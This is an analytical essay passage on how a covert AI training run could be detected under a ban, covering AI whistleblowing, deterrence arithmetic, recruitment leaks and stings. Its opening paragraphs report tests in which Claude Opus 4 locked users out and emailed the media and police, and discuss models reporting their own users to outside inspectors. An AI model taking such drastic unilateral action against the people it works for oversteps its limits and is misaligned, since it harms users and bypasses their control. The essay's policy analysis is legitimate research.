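A model has to do more to report wrongdoing than to refuse to take part in it, but some models have already tried to report it in tests. In May 2025 Anthropic described experiments in which Claude Opus 4 had control of a computer, saw evidence of serious misconduct by its users and was told to take initiative. It sometimes locked the users out or emailed the media and the police. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that this behaviour varied widely between families of models. It was more common when models were told to act morally, and less common when they had a more complex task or a detailed procedure to follow. Organisers of a covert run would presumably give their systems complex tasks and detailed procedures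 without telling them to act morally, which would probably make reporting less likely.

Models also have to tell the right person. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) studies an assistant that finds a hidden message without being told to look for one. It contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which the agent that reported secret coordination had been assigned to spy on the others. It also cites work in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet found malicious instructions hidden in data and warned its user. Warning the user is sensible when an outsider has planted the instructions, but in a covert training run the user is the violator, so the warning would never reach the inspectorate.

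A message sent from a computer with no outside connection would not reach the inspectorate. If the computer did have a connection, the organisers could block the inspectorate's address. Running the same model in a thousand places would not provide a thousand independent chances of a report, because all the copies have had the same training. If one copy fails to recognise the violation, the others will probably fail too.

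False reports would be a serious problem. If AI systems in one country did ten million engineering tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, the inspectorate would receive 100 false reports a day from that country alone. Governments would also object that a model able to contact foreign inspectors might disclose lawful military secrets by mistake. They are more likely to accept models that refuse than models that report, and refusal does not need a secure channel.

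### The fear of a leak

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a principle from cryptography to explain when the fear of exposure would stop a government from cheating. A party that wants to cheat without anyone noticing will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught is greater than the gain from cheating. With a chance of detection $P$, a cost $C$ and a gain $G$, this means

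$$P \times C > G.$$

Under the middle estimates, a company would decide against a covert training run if the penalty for getting caught were a little more than twice the expected gain. That seems achievable, since its executives might face prison. For a state project with a 7% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be about fourteen times the gain. A government that expected the finished model to give it a decisive military advantage might not fear any penalty that much, especially if the violation were reported after the model was ready.

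A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust ии compute* objects that this reasoning works only if an alarm means that somebody cheated. Suppose other governments imposed the penalty after any report, and half of all innocent states were falsely reported. Cheating would then add only 3.5 percentage points to a state's risk of punishment instead of 7, because the state would often be punished even if it complied. In practice, other governments would probably stop punishing anyone on such reports. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the inspectorate can confirm what insiders tell it.

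But leaders do not know the rate at which their staff would report them. A nervous leader might act as if it were ten times higher, and a confident one might ignore it. Publicity, rewards and an occasional successful whistleblower could make leaders more nervous at little cost.

Even when fear does not stop a project, it can slow it down. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project and says that a standard American government background check can take months or years. A secret AI project would need stricter checks. If a government wanted 200 researchers and each check took a year, hiring might take longer than training the model. The government could avoid much of that delay by choosing people who already had security clearance, but few of them are likely to be leading AI researchers.

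Recruitment also creates witnesses, because candidates who turn down the job may know what it is. Suppose the organisers tell candidates what the work is, and half decline. They would have to tell 400 people to hire 200. If each of the 200 who declined has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the offer in a given year, the chance of at least one report within 21 months is about 30%. The 200 who accepted, at the middle rate for a state project, would add only about 2%. Organisers could avoid this by describing the job vaguely until a recruit had started, but then they would risk hiring people who objected once they knew.

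Scher suggests making recruitment even riskier with sting operations, in which investigators pretend to run a covert project and see who agrees to join. A real recruiter would then have to worry that candidates would report every offer to show they were law-abiding. Stings would work best against private groups. In a closed country, foreign investigators could hardly run them without the government's help, and a researcher who got an offer from an actual ministry would probably know it was genuine.

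Dividing the work to limit what each person knows can also slow it down. At Los Alamos, General Leslie Groves wanted the Manhattan Project's scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but Oppenheimer insisted on regular meetings where they could discuss the whole problem, because he believed the bomb would take longer without them. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was among the scientists who benefited from that openness. The organisers of a covert training run would face the same choice between secrecy and speed, although AI systems that could do the work of several departments would make it easier to keep people apart.

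Scher expects that a ban with criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this estimate informal and speculative. If effort were proportional to the number of researchers, a field of 30,000 would still have the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 at work, enough for at least one project the size of DeepSeek's. They would find it hard to work together if scattered across private groups that feared the police. But a government could bring them together and promise not to prosecute them, so the penalties would deter its own project far less.
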